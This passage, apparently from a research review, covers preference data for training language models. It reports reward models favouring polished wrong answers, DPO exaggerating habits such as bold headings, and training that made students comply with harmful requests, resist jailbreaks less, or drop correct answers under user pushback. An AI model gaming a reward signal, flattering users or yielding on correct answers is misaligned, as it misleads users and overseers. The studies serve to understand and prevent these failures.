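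Zhang and colleagues also tested how little data it takes to create such a preference. They first trained a reward model on a version of UltraFeedback with every pair containing the format removed. It preferred lists 51% of the time and bold text 57.5%. When they added controlled pairs with the formatted version labelled as chosen, making up 0.7% of the data, the preference rose to 77.5% for lists and 88% for bold.

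Controlled pairs probably have so much influence because their two texts differ only in format, so a reward model can lower its loss on them only by rewarding the preferred format. In an ordinary pair of responses from different models, the one with a list also differs in many other ways that could explain the label.

### A plain correct answer against a polished wrong one

In *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested whether style can outweigh quality for reward models. They used GPT-4o to write both answers for most prompts, so that a reward model couldn't choose between them by their source. They planted factual errors in chat answers and had people check them. For mathematics and code, they sampled several answers and kept one correct and one incorrect. Each answer appeared in three versions: concise, detailed plain text, and detailed text with markdown.

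One prompt asks about Schrödinger's cat, a thought experiment about superposition, in which a system is in two states at once. The reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B scored a correct one-sentence answer 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement", a different quantum effect, made the answer wrong but lowered its score only to 4.47. Adding a final clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong answer raised its score to 4.66, higher than the correct answer's.

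The longer answer won because the extra clause raised the reward model's score by 0.19, while the error lowered it by only 0.01.

Liu and colleagues tested nearly 40 reward models in 2024 and reported accuracy separately for pairs in which the correct answer's styling was more elaborate than, the same as or plainer than the incorrect answer's. Random guessing would score 50%.

| Model | Correct answer more elaborate | Same style | Wrong answer more elaborate |
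|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork (8B) | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| Nemotron (340B) | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% |
| FsfairX (8B) | 86.5% | 71.3% | 43.3% |
| BTRM (7B) | 90.7% | 69.7% | 34.5% |
| SOLAR (10.7B) | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% |

A reward model that ignored style would be equally accurate in all three columns. Skywork, which had the highest average accuracy, was 42 points less accurate in the last column than in the first. SOLAR did better when the correct answer was plainer, so reward models don't inevitably prefer elaborate styling.

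Style has the most influence when a reward model has trouble judging the content. Skywork averaged 95.7% on safety prompts, where the two answers often differ in whether they refuse a request. When the wrong answer had more elaborate styling, Skywork scored only 28.4% in mathematics and 30.7% in code, where the answers may differ by a single faulty step.

The effect of style also depends on the preference data. Liu and colleagues compared reward models trained on four datasets. Average accuracy was 60.1% for HH-RLHF, whose responses come from one model family, but only 54.1% for Nectar and 52.2% for Chatbot Arena votes, which compare many models. DPO models trained on the same data scored higher, at 62.1%, 58.8% and 57.5%, when their implicit rewards were computed properly, but the order was the same. This fits the idea that cross-model pairs teach models to rely on style, but the datasets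 also differ in their prompts and labellers.

RM-Bench holds the key fact fixed but lets other content vary. In its chat portion, concise correct answers average 40 tokens and elaborate wrong ones average 489. A 40-token answer must leave out explanation that a reader might value, so the pull toward longer answers may partly reflect a reasonable preference for detail, though not when the detailed answer is wrong.

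People make similar mistakes. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji asked crowd workers, experts and language models to compare deliberately flawed answers. Judges sometimes rated answers with factual errors above ones that were too short or had grammatical mistakes.

### People and reward models judging the same edits

A reward model's preference for lists is an error only if people don't share it. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, collected human and model choices on the same pairs. They studied five features:

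- length, meaning extra words without extra substance
- structure, such as lists in place of prose
- jargon
- sycophancy, meaning flattery or excessive agreement with the user
- vagueness, meaning many broad claims in place of a few specific ones

For each feature, GPT-4o rewrote an answer to each of 100 questions to increase the feature. For instance, a plain statement that exercise helps maintain healthy blood pressure became one about "hemodynamic homeostasis". Rewriting can also change a text in unintended ways, so GPT-4o then rewrote the new version to reduce the feature. Only the two rewrites were compared, so that both texts carried similar traces of GPT-4o's editing.

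Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. The researchers used two measures:

skew = share of pairs in which a judge prefers the version with more of the feature

miscalibration = share of pairs in which a model's choice differs from the human majority's

Under this approach, a reward model's skew should match the human skew, which need not be 50%. The table shows the average for four reward models trained on the same preference data.

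| Feature increased | People preferring it | Reward models preferring it |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | About 90% | About 90% |
| Sycophancy | About 50% | Somewhat less |
| Length | 33.7% | 60.1% |
| Jargon | 20.9% | 47.5% |
| Vagueness | Far less than the reward models | About 61% |

Reward models' preferences matched people's on lists but differed sharply on padding, jargon and vagueness. Three commercial models acting as judges had a different weakness, preferring the sycophantic version about 75% to 85% of the time.

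Miscalibration was only 12.6% for structure but above 50% for jargon and vagueness. These figures partly reflect how skewed the choices were. Two judges who each independently picked the list 90% of the time would disagree on about 18% of pairs, so 12.6% is only a little better than that. For jargon, choosing independently at the rates in the table would give disagreement on about 49% of pairs, so the reward models did no better than chance at predicting which jargon-heavy answers people would accept.

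The human majority is also a noisy standard for some features. Bharadwaj and colleagues scored annotators' agreement as 1 for a unanimous vote and two thirds for a two-to-one vote, so three people tossing coins would average 75%. The annotators averaged 71.9% for length and 74.1% for sycophancy, against 85.7% for vagueness, where the three annotators were the researchers themselves. A single majority vote about length therefore means little, but the overall 33.7% is still too far below half to be chance.

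The reward models' training data helps explain the results. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, annotators chose the structured response 65.5% of the time when the other was unstructured, and the response with jargon 54.4% of the time when the other had none. In the edited pairs, where nothing else differed, people preferred lists more strongly, but their slight preference for jargon became a clear dislike. Jargon in ordinary data probably comes with expert content, and a reward model that learned to value the jargon itself would make the mistake seen in the edited pairs.

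### Features nobody listed in advance

Arena's formula and the edited pairs can detect only the features that researchers thought to include. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, found features without a preset list. They embedded both responses in each pair, subtracted one embedding from the other, and trained a sparse autoencoder on the differences. This small network describes each difference with about four active features out of 32. GPT-5 then described each feature in plain language after reading examples in which that feature was strongly active. The researchers used a regression to estimate how much each feature changed a response's chance of winning, with the length difference held constant.

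The method identified formatting as a factor without being told to look for it. In Arena votes, a response with more headings, lists and bold text had a win rate 19 points higher, and the two responses differed in this way in 45% of pairs. Refusing the user's request had a larger effect, lowering the win rate by 31 points. The researchers had removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and code, so formatting may matter less in Arena votes as a whole.

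The 19 points look inconsistent with Arena's small markdown weights. Under LMSYS's formula, going from one unit less to one unit more of lists, headers and bold text together would change the win rate by only about four points. The main reason may be that Movva and colleagues' regression has no term for the source model. If the models that voters liked used more markdown, the regression would attribute part of their success to the markdown, whereas Arena's formula would attribute it to the models. The two studies also used different votes and prompts.

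The method also confirmed that PRISM's pairs differ mainly in style, tone and refusals, while Community Alignment's differ mostly in topics and values.

### Is style a legitimate preference?

Community Alignment provides good evidence that some preference for formatting is real. Movva and colleagues found that writing in paragraphs instead of bullet points lowered a response's win rate in that dataset by 48 points. A single model wrote both responses, so voters can't have been rewarding a better source model. In the edited pairs, too, people preferred structure, choosing it about 90% of the time.

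But Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of Community Alignment's annotators prefer paragraphs to lists, and annotators differed more on this feature than on any other. A fixed bonus for lists would be wrong for those annotators, and for anyone asking a question that suits prose.

The evidence that length itself sways preferences is weaker. Arena voters favour longer answers, and MultiPref annotators chose the much longer response 73% of the time, but people rejected most of the answers that GPT-4o had lengthened. The simplest explanation is that longer answers usually win because of their extra content. However, the annotators who judged the edited answers had to justify their choices in writing, while Arena visitors can vote after a glance. Some of the length effect in votes may therefore come from people who didn't read closely enough to notice the padding.

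A regression can't tell whether people prefer a longer answer for its length or for the better content that comes with it. If a better model writes longer answers because it covers more of the question, the regression credits length with some of that benefit and lowers the model's estimated strength. If the model only pads its answers, that reduction is fair. LMSYS acknowledges this problem, noting that working through a reasoning problem step by step makes an answer both longer and better. It planned randomised trials to separate the two effects. Until such trials take place with ordinary visitors, a style-controlled ranking estimates how models would compare if their answers looked alike, not how much people value the answers the models give.

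Whether a reward model counts as biased also depends on the standard. Zhang and colleagues treat a 50% win rate between formatted and unformatted versions as unbiased, so a reward model that chooses the list 90% of the time is badly biased. Bharadwaj and colleagues' standard is agreement with people, which the same model meets almost perfectly. Agreement with people seems the better aim for a reward model meant to represent human preferences, provided that those people read the answers carefully. But Zhang and colleagues point out that even a genuine preference for formatting can cause trouble in training, because a policy can add bold text far more easily than it can improve an answer.

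## When does "the stronger model wrote it" work as a quality label?

Labelling the stronger model's response as preferred works when that model is reliably better than the other on the prompts in the dataset, and when training stops before the policy learns much about the other differences between the two. Ai2 used this method successfully for Olmo 3. Researchers who used it to train other models gained almost nothing, even with the same two source models as Ai2.

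### Learning from a difference

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate example answers, so training on answers worse than its own tends to make it worse. DPO learns from the difference between two answers. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, propose that learning from this difference, the "delta", can improve a model even when both answers are worse than its own.

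In one experiment, researchers removed from UltraFeedback every response by a model rated near or above Llama-3.2-3B on Chatbot Arena. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B to imitate the remaining chosen responses lowered its average on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1. Training it with DPO on the remaining preference pairs instead raised the average to 64.5.

Next they labeled answers by source model. For 50,000 prompts, they marked Llama-3.1-8B's answers as chosen and those of a 3B model from the same family as rejected. DPO on these pairs raised the 8B model's average from 63.9 to 64.3, and reversing the labels lowered it to 63.2. Both changes are small but in the directions the hypothesis predicts.

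In their main test, Geng and colleagues repeated the preference stage of Tülu 3 with the same prompts and starting model but replaced every response. Ai2 had originally collected responses from large models to about 271,000 prompts and had GPT-4o score them, which cost roughly $10,000. In the test, a small model wrote all the chosen responses, the next smaller model in its family wrote all the rejected ones, and no judge scored them.

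| Preference data | Chosen model's own average | Tülu 3 8B after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | – | 63.0 |

These are averages over 11 benchmarks. Nearly all of the 0.4-point lead over the original data comes from AlpacaEval 2, and the averages over the other ten differ by at most 0.1. The Qwen data therefore performed about as well as the original data, with about 6% of the computation for generating responses. Data from the same two Qwen models also matched the original preference data for Olmo 2 7B, at 55.0 against 54.8.

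### How often the label is right

GPT-4o's judgments matched the size-based label on 80.5% of the Qwen 3B and 1.5B pairs. GPT-4o wrote neither response, so its judgments couldn't be biased toward its own writing, though they could still be biased toward a particular style.

Training on GPT-4o's labels instead of the size-based ones lowered the average score slightly, from 63.4 to 62.9. The main drop was on AlpacaEval 2, which corrects for length. Geng and colleagues think GPT-4o's preference for longer answers was responsible, since the model trained on its labels wrote about 200 characters more per answer on that benchmark.

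Knowing which model wrote a response is still enough to predict every size-based label, however accurate the labels are. It seems to have helped that many of the differences between these two models were useful. Geng and colleagues read through the pairs and found some where only the 3B model got a sum or program right, some where it gave more detail, and some where it showed its working while the 1.5B model gave only an answer.

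Chosen responses were also shorter on average than rejected ones (709 versus 777 tokens), the reverse of the usual length cue. This was probably because the smaller model sometimes repeated itself until it hit the length limit. A policy could not have gained much from these pairs by writing longer responses.

### How wide the gap must be

Geng and colleagues tested how much difference is enough by making 21 datasets, one for each pairing of the seven Qwen 2.5 sizes, always with the larger model's response as chosen. GPT-4o scored 10,000 responses from each model on a scale of 1 to 5. Benchmark results improved as the gap in average score widened to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. The original Tülu 3 data fell on the flat part of the same curve, which helps explain why much weaker responses could produce equally good results.

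The quality of the chosen responses mattered less. Once they were about as good as those of the student (the model being trained), better ones added little. Responses from the 1.5B model, much weaker than the student, helped less than expected from the size of the gap.

Pairing responses from the 72B model with responses from the 32B or 14B model made the student worse than before training. In both cases the student became less likely to write either response, which the DPO loss permits as long as the rejected response's likelihood falls further. Geng and colleagues suspect that this drop does the most harm when both responses are much better than the student's own, because training then pushes the student away from good answers. They did not test that explanation separately.

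Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested the method in *Decomposing the Delta* on models that reason at length before answering. They trained Nemotron-8B, an open Nvidia model, on pairs of answers to 16,500 mathematics problems. Pairs from two small reasoning models, with s1-7B's answer labelled better than s1-3B's, improved it about as much as pairs from the far stronger DeepSeek-R1 in which a program had checked which answer was correct.

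They then kept s1-3B as the rejected model and replaced the chosen model with stronger ones, up to 49 billion parameters. Mathematics scores barely changed, but science and code scores kept rising, so the levelling-off that Geng and colleagues saw may depend on the student and the task. The gap within each pair also matters, since training on the 5,000 pairs with the widest gaps worked about as well as training on all 16,500.

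They also deliberately marked wrong answers as chosen over correct ones in pairs from a single model, and the student's mathematics score still rose slightly above its starting 71.1%. Some of the benefit of DPO in that setting evidently doesn't depend on the correct answer being labeled as chosen. A higher benchmark score after training is therefore only indirect evidence that the labels were good. The drop that Geng and colleagues saw after reversing their labels is stronger evidence.

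### What the theorem requires

Geng and colleagues also prove a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression, a simple method that sorts points into two classes. Each point is a list of d random numbers. The true rule and every model are directions in the same space, and each classifies a point by which side of the plane perpendicular to its direction the point is on. A model's accuracy depends only on the angle between its direction and the true one. An angle of 36° gives 80% accuracy, and 90° gives 50%.

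Two teachers label every point. Training pushes the student toward the stronger teacher's label and away from the weaker teacher's, so on average the student moves along the difference between the teachers' directions. Mistakes the teachers share cancel out. The useful part of the difference points toward the true rule, because the stronger teacher is closer to it. The rest comes from mistakes the teachers don't share.

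Under a simplified preference loss, the student improves if

(α_c − α_r) × (1 − α_0²) > α_0 × overlap

α_c, α_r and α_0 are the cosines of the angles that the stronger teacher, the weaker teacher and the student make with the true direction. The overlap measures how far the teachers' unshared mistakes point the same way as the student's own. The left side is the useful signal, which grows with the gap between the teachers and shrinks as the student gets better. The right side is the harm from reinforcing mistakes the student already makes.

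For example, suppose a student has 80% accuracy and its two teachers have 70% and 60%. The cosines are 0.81, 0.59 and 0.31, so the left side is 0.28 × 0.35, or about 0.10, and the overlap must stay below 0.12. When d is large, random mistakes are almost at right angles, so they overlap very little. With more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of randomly drawn teacher pairs at these accuracies would improve the student, even though both teachers are less accurate than the student.

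The improvement can be tiny. If all the mistakes in this example are unrelated, stopping at the best point takes the student from 80% to only about 80.2%. Training indefinitely would lower it to about 57%, below both teachers, because the difference between the teachers would eventually outweigh what the student knew at the start. The theorem guarantees improvement only for a limited amount of training. It explains why the difference between two weak teachers can improve a student, but not why language models gain several points.

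Its most doubtful assumption for language models is that mistakes are random. Suppose the student already uses too many bulleted lists, and the stronger model uses more of them than the weaker one. The difference between the teachers then matches the student's fault, and training makes it worse. A source cue that points the same way in every pair is this kind of systematic error. Teachers from the same family help because the habits they share cancel, but any habit that grows with model size remains.

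### Olmo 3

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how Ai2 applied the idea to full-scale models. For the Think models, which reason before answering, Qwen3 32B wrote the chosen responses and Qwen3 0.6B the rejected ones, for 200,000 prompts. There were too few open models with visible reasoning to build the usual varied pool of models.

More supervised fine-tuning on Qwen3 32B's reasoning made Olmo 3 worse, but DPO that paired such responses with much worse ones helped. In the 32-billion-parameter Think model, DPO raised the score on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, from 66.2 to 70.7, and on the coding test LiveCodeBench from 75.8 to 81.9. But accuracy on IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions, fell from 83.9 to 80.6.

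For the Instruct models, which answer directly, Ai2 also wanted judged pairs from many models. It first updated its older method with better source models and a newer judge, GPT-4.1, but got no improvement. Ettinger and colleagues attribute this to the source models being too uniformly good, which left little contrast between chosen and rejected responses. They fixed the problem by making the rejected responses worse.

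| Preference data | Average on nine benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None (7B development model) | 51.9 |
| Olmo 2 preference data | 55.5 |
| Newer source models and judge | 55.4 |
| … always including weak models | 56.3 |
| … and rejecting the lowest-scoring response | 57.4 |
| Qwen3 32B over 0.6B, no judge | 57.6 |
| Judged and unjudged pairs together | 60.4 |

Training on the unjudged pairs worked as well overall as training on the best judged pairs. It gave higher scores on mathematics (79.1 against 72.6) but lower scores on IFEval (78.6 against 82.3). Combining the two sets raised the average across the nine benchmarks by 2.8 points over unjudged pairs alone. More than two thirds of that gain came from BIG-Bench Hard, a reasoning benchmark, and the other eight rose by about one point on average.

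*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports that the final mix for Olmo 3 Instruct contains 125,000 pairs of each kind, plus 10,000 multi-turn conversations. GPT-4.1 chose the judged pairs from the responses of 23 open models, so no single model's habits consistently match the label.

Scores on AlpacaEval and on a set of logic puzzles peaked at around 75,000 to 100,000 unjudged pairs, then stalled or fell with more data, so Ettinger and colleagues treated the amount of data as a setting to tune. The theorem also implies a best stopping point.

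### The case against a single pair

The strongest evidence against the method comes from Curci and colleagues. They took the preference data for Olmo 2 1B, in which a language model had judged responses from many models, and replaced every response with new ones from a single pair of models, always labeling the larger model's response as chosen. They trained six released chat models and compared the average change on seven benchmarks, in percentage points.

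| Model in training | Many models, judged | Qwen3 4B over 0.6B | Average of five single pairs | Nine models, no judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | +3.18 | +0.15 | +0.55 | +1.45 |
| Gemma 2 2B | +3.83 | +1.64 | +0.82 | +2.00 |
| Qwen1.5 4B | +2.64 | −1.02 | +0.15 | +0.54 |
| Mistral 7B | +0.52 | −0.71 | +0.14 | +0.06 |
| Qwen1.5 7B | +1.14 | −2.99 | – | – |
| Aya 23 8B | +1.77 | +0.76 | – | – |

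The judged data gave better results for all six models. Curci and colleagues also trained Olmo 2 1B, the model Ai2 had designed the prompts for. Training on the original data raised its score on four benchmarks by 4.80 points, while training on the single pairs lowered it by 0.14 on average, so a mismatch between the prompts and the model can't explain the result.

The figures for Qwen3 4B over 0.6B probably overstate the damage. Those runs used the same learning rates as the judged data, and Curci and colleagues later found that the highest of these rates often hurt performance badly on single-pair data. When they searched lower rates in later runs, the losses mostly turned into small gains, though these were still well short of the gains from judged data.

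Length explains only part of the shortfall. The chosen response was longer in about 82% of the Qwen3 pairs, while Olmo 2 32B and 1B wrote answers of similar length. The Olmo pair did better than the Qwen3 pairs on average for the four models that Curci and colleagues trained on all five pairs, but the Qwen3 pairs did better for training Olmo 2 1B.

To test whether variety alone would help, they used several model pairs instead of one. They sorted nine models into three tiers by benchmark score and drew each pair from two different tiers, always marking the higher tier's response as chosen. This beat the average result from a single model pair for three of the four trained models. Much of the improvement was in instruction-following. Qwen1.5 4B gained 9.11 points on IFEval but lost 3.11 on grade-school mathematics.

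Most of the nine models were new, so the test changed more than the number of sources. Mixing the seven models from the earlier single pairs is a cleaner comparison, and it improved on the average single pair by only 0.2 to 0.4 points for three models and not at all for the fourth. Variety seems to help a little, but most of the original data's advantage remains unexplained and could come from the judge, the particular source models, or both. Curci and colleagues did not remove the style cues and retrain, so their evidence that the cues cause the shortfall is indirect.

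Ai2, for Olmo 3, and Curci and colleagues both used Qwen3 32B's responses as the preferred ones and Qwen3 0.6B's as the rejected ones. Ai2 gained 5.7 points from this on a 7B model, while Curci and colleagues gained at most 0.7 on any of five models, so the source models alone don't determine whether the label works. Ai2 and Geng and colleagues mostly trained models of seven or eight billion parameters that had no preference training yet, whereas Curci and colleagues mostly trained finished chat models. That could account for much of the difference, but it doesn't explain the result for Olmo 2 1B, which also had no prior preference training and gained plenty from judged data. Benchmark choice explains little, since Geng and colleagues' gains average more than four points even without AlpacaEval 2. Nobody has yet trained the same student on Ai2's data and on Curci and colleagues' data with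 the same settings.

### Conditions for using the label

On this evidence, the source model is a sound quality label when all of these conditions hold:

- The stronger model is clearly better on the kinds of prompt in the dataset, by around half a point or more on a judge's five-point scale. Parameter count is a fair guide within a family but not across families: Gemma 2 2B outscores Qwen1.5 4B.
- It is also no worse on other traits that the developer cares about. A larger model can be easier to jailbreak or quicker to agree with a mistaken user, and the student can learn that difference too.
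- The chosen responses are not far below the student's own standard, and the rejected ones are not far above it.
- Differences unrelated to quality are small or vary from pair to pair. A developer can check this before training by testing how well length and formatting alone predict the label.
- The developer uses a low enough learning rate and stops training when scores on separate benchmarks stop rising, even if the policy is still getting better at ranking its training pairs.
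- The aim is to improve a policy. All of these experiments trained policies directly, and none trained a separate reward model, which would also have to compare answers from the same source.

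## What goes wrong when a policy is optimised on stronger-over-weaker pairs?

A policy trained on stronger-over-weaker pairs can pick up any habit that separates the two source models and take it much further than either model does. The damage is easy to miss because benchmark scores often hold steady or rise, as they did for Olmo 3.

### From three bold headings to eighty-one

Geng and colleagues demonstrated the effect with bold section headings, which a program can count. They had Llama-3.2-3B answer ordinary prompts with an exact number of bold sections, then trained the same model on 16,384 of these examples. The table shows the average number of headings the trained model wrote for new prompts.

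| Training | Headings per answer |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| DPO, three headings over two | 81.1 |
| DPO, two headings over three | 1.1 |
| DPO, three headings over three | 6.1 |
| Imitating answers with three headings | 4.4 |
| Imitating answers with nine headings | 24.6 |

DPO on pairs in which the chosen answer had three headings and the rejected answer had two made a model write 81 headings, although it already wrote more than three before training. In one example the count rose from 5 to 89, and by the end of the answer almost every word was its own bold heading. DPO on pairs with equal heading counts changed almost nothing, so the one-heading difference caused the increase. The same model wrote all the chosen and rejected answers, so the pairs contained no source cue.

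The pairs show that three headings are preferred to two, but no pair shows that six are enough. Suppose the chosen answer always has one more heading than the rejected one, and the implicit reward adds an amount w for each heading. The reward gap in every pair is then w, so increasing w always lowers the loss. By DPO's exact solution, each extra heading multiplies an answer's probability by e^(w/β).

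Suppose that, under the starting model, each further heading makes an answer five times less likely. While e^(w/β) is below five, the policy writes only a few more headings than the starting model. Above five, every additional heading makes the answer more likely, so the policy keeps adding them until it reaches its length limit. With β = 0.1, it reaches this threshold at w = 0.16, where the predicted chance that the chosen answer wins is only 54%. These numbers are invented, and Geng and colleagues used a version of DPO that adjusts for length, but the example shows how a slight preference can become an extreme one.

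The DPO loss also does nothing to stop the runaway growth in headings. It depends only on the probabilities of the answers in the training pairs, which here had two or three headings, so it doesn't penalise the policy for writing eighty. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the KL penalty applies to the answers that the policy writes.

The 81.1 may be near the top of the range, because Geng and colleagues tried several training settings and kept the best run. Imitating nine-heading answers also overshot, to 24.6, so imitation can exaggerate a feature too. But only DPO pushed the count far above the model's starting point using answers with fewer headings than the model started with.

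### Safety after training on a stronger model's answers

*More is Less* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied whether models refuse harmful requests, a trait less visible than all-bold text. The researchers took six open models with seven or eight billion parameters from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families and fine-tuned each on 50,000 general examples and 50,000 safety examples. They then built preference pairs for the same 10,000 safety prompts in seven ways and trained each model on each set with DPO.

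Each trained model was tested for safety on 100 harmful requests. GPT-4o scored the replies from 1 (least harmful) to 5 (most harmful). The success rate is the share of requests whose replies scored 5, so a lower rate is safer.

| Chosen response | Rejected response | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B v0.3 | Qwen 2.5 7B | Average of all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's | Student's own | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.54 |
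| A larger open model's | Student's own | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| The one people preferred in the original dataset | Student's own | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| Best from six models of similar size | Worst from the same six | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Best from 11 models, including GPT-4o | Worst from the same 11 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| The one people preferred in the original dataset | The one people rejected | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.26 |
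| Student's best | Student's worst | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.29 | 0.14 |

Llama 3.1 8B complied with 56 of the 100 harmful requests after training on pairs that labelled GPT-4o's answer as better than its own. After training on its own ranked answers, it complied with 16. Where the table lists a "best" or "worst" response, a reward model chose it.

A parallel set of runs on 10,000 general prompts from UltraFeedback showed no comparable drop in general ability. Each model's average on five standard benchmarks varied by no more than 0.02 between recipes, though some individual scores varied more. When Mistral 7B v0.3 learned from pairs with GPT-4o's answers as chosen, rather than from its own ranked answers, it scored higher on a test of truthfulness (0.50 against 0.39) and lower on a test of general knowledge (0.37 against 0.43). These runs used different prompts from the safety runs, so they don't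 show what happened to the benchmark scores of the models that became less safe.

### Separability and the training loss

Wang and colleagues looked for the cause by comparing the GPT-4o pairs with pairs the student wrote itself. On the GPT-4o pairs, the DPO loss fell almost to zero within the first few training steps and stayed there. On the student's own pairs, it fell slowly and remained fairly high.

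They then tested how easily chosen and rejected responses could be told apart by training a linear classifier to output 1 for chosen responses and 0 for rejected ones. On the GPT-4o pairs, nearly every score was close to 1 or 0, and the chosen and rejected scores almost never overlapped. On the student's own pairs, they overlapped much more. The researchers concluded that the students trained on GPT-4o pairs had lowered their loss by learning superficial patterns, with little effect on how they treated harmful requests.

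Finally, Wang and colleagues plotted the classifier's loss against the harmful-request success rate for every combination of student and dataset. Students trained on the most separable data were the least safe. Students were safest when the data was moderately separable, and less safe when the classifier could hardly tell the responses apart. They suggest that chosen and rejected responses in the least separable data differ too little in safety, or that the labels contradict one another.

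That explanation is reasonable, but the evidence is a correlation between recipes that differ in many other ways. No experiment varied separability while keeping the safety content of the pairs fixed. The student's own ranked pairs gave the safest models, so if those pairs happen to be moderately separable, moderate separability will look best even if something else made the models safer.

### The controls that didn't help

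If the students were exploiting an obvious cue, removing it should make them safer. Wang and colleagues tried this on the pairs that compared a human-preferred response with the student's own, where the success rate was initially 0.51.

| Change to the pairs | Harmful-request success |
|---|---|
| None | 0.51 |
| Equal average length for chosen and rejected responses | 0.49 |
| Formatting and stray markers removed | 0.60 |
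| Only pairs whose responses were equally relevant to the prompt | 0.53 |

None of the three changes helped. With 100 requests, a rate near 0.5 has a margin of error of about ±0.10, so a small benefit or harm could have gone undetected, but a fix would have shown up clearly.

Source cues may still matter. The researchers made each change separately, and when Sun and colleagues controlled the length or formatting of responses, their classifiers could still identify a source model more than nine times in ten. Even with equal average lengths, length could be a cue within particular kinds of prompt. The result does rule out the simplest explanation, that length or markdown alone made the students unsafe.

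### How far to trust the safety result

The gap between 0.56 and 0.16 is much too large to be due to chance in a sample of 100 prompts, and Wang and colleagues found the same pattern with 10,000 prompts from HH-RLHF. The order among the safer recipes is less certain. The student's own ranked pairs gave the lowest rate for all six models, but for three of them the next-lowest rate was at most 0.03 higher.

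The size of the effect also depends on the measure. A cruder test, which looks for stock refusal phrases, gave an average success rate of 0.77 when GPT-4o's answers were the chosen ones and 0.54 with the student's own ranked answers. On Llama 2 7B, the student's own answers showed no advantage on this test (0.66 against 0.64).

A bigger problem is that the safest recipe differs from the GPT-4o recipe in three ways. Both responses come from the same model, that model is the student, and a reward model has judged them. The study has no condition in which a single model other than the student wrote both responses and the reward model ranked them, so it doesn't show whether the responses only need to come from the same model or need to come from the student.

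One comparison in the table is cleaner because two recipes use the same human-preferred responses. One recipe pairs them with the responses that people rejected, and the other pairs them with the student's own responses. On Llama 3.1 8B, the success rate was 0.27 with the human-rejected responses and 0.64 with the student's. Since the chosen text was the same, the harm must have come from the responses it was paired with.

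One explanation is that the student learned to recognise and avoid its own writing. Lee and colleagues note that in DPO the push away from rejected responses often outweighs the pull toward chosen ones, and here the rejected responses were exactly what the student would normally write. Another explanation is that some safety labels were wrong, because nobody checked that the student's own response was the less safe one. The student had been fine-tuned on 50,000 safety examples, so some of its responses were probably sound refusals, and rejecting those trains it not to refuse. Judging the responses sharply lowered the success rate even with 11 source models, which fits the second explanation.

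*Safety Is Not Universal* (2026) reports a case where training on a stronger model's refusals made the student safer. The chosen responses were successful refusals by Google's Gemini, and the rejected ones were harmful outputs that the student, a one-billion-parameter Llama model, had produced. The training pairs left out prompts about Native Americans. After training, the student resisted 73% of about 2,000 such prompts, up from 32%. In a separate run that left out one type of manipulation, its resistance to that type rose from 6% to 39%. The chosen response was safer than the rejected one in every pair, which was not guaranteed in Wang and colleagues' unjudged pairs.

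*Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) compared two sources of chosen refusals for safety training. Human-written refusals were very different from what the model would have written, and training on them made it refuse too often and forget other skills. Refusals that the model wrote itself when given a special instruction caused neither problem.

Near-zero training loss is weaker evidence of a source shortcut than it seems, because a policy can fit its pairs and learn nothing useful even when they all come from one model. Curci and colleagues also took their policies' high accuracy on the training pairs as a sign of reward hacking. But *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes DPO on pairs that a small Brazilian-Portuguese model had written itself. The trained model ranked those pairs almost perfectly, but its freely written answers didn't change, even on the training prompts. A very low loss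 does show that the policy has little left to learn from the pairs. Wang and colleagues kept training for three passes through the data with the same settings for every recipe, so some of the harm may have come from training too long on pairs that the student could already rank.

### When the stronger model has the worse habit

The stronger model may also be worse on a trait that nobody considered when choosing it. Geng and colleagues tested their Tülu 3 8B students on three sets of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. Before preference training, the student resisted 90.1% of them on average.

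| Preference data | Chosen model's own resistance | Rejected model's own resistance | Student's resistance after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 71.1% | 66.8% | 89.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 80.5% | 74.4% | 82.0% |
| Original Tülu 3 data | – | – | 79.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.6% | 71.1% | 74.7% |

Resistance to jailbreaks fell most with Qwen 3B over 1.5B, the only pair whose chosen model was the easier one to jailbreak. It was also the pair that had matched the original Tülu 3 data on benchmarks. Geng and colleagues suspect that the gap between these two models pointed in the wrong direction on safety. That can't be the only cause, because resistance also fell with the other pairs and with the original data. They attribute the general decline to the prompts, which all four datasets shared and which may offer little chance to learn about safety.

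Four datasets are too few to establish a pattern. A later study of a different trait varied the source models much more systematically.

### How students learned to give in

Blank and colleagues studied how often models abandon a correct answer when a user objects. They picked 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model they tested answered correctly. After each answer, they challenged the model with one of 11 objections, such as "Are you sure?" or a claim that a textbook disagreed. The sycophantic agreement rate is the percentage of challenges after which the model switched to a wrong answer, averaged over the 11 objections.

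| Model and training data | Sycophantic agreement rate |
|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B before preference training | 12.5% |
| … after DPO on the full mix | 31.6% |
| … after the final reinforcement learning stage | 33.0% |
| … after DPO on the judged pairs only | 21.1% |
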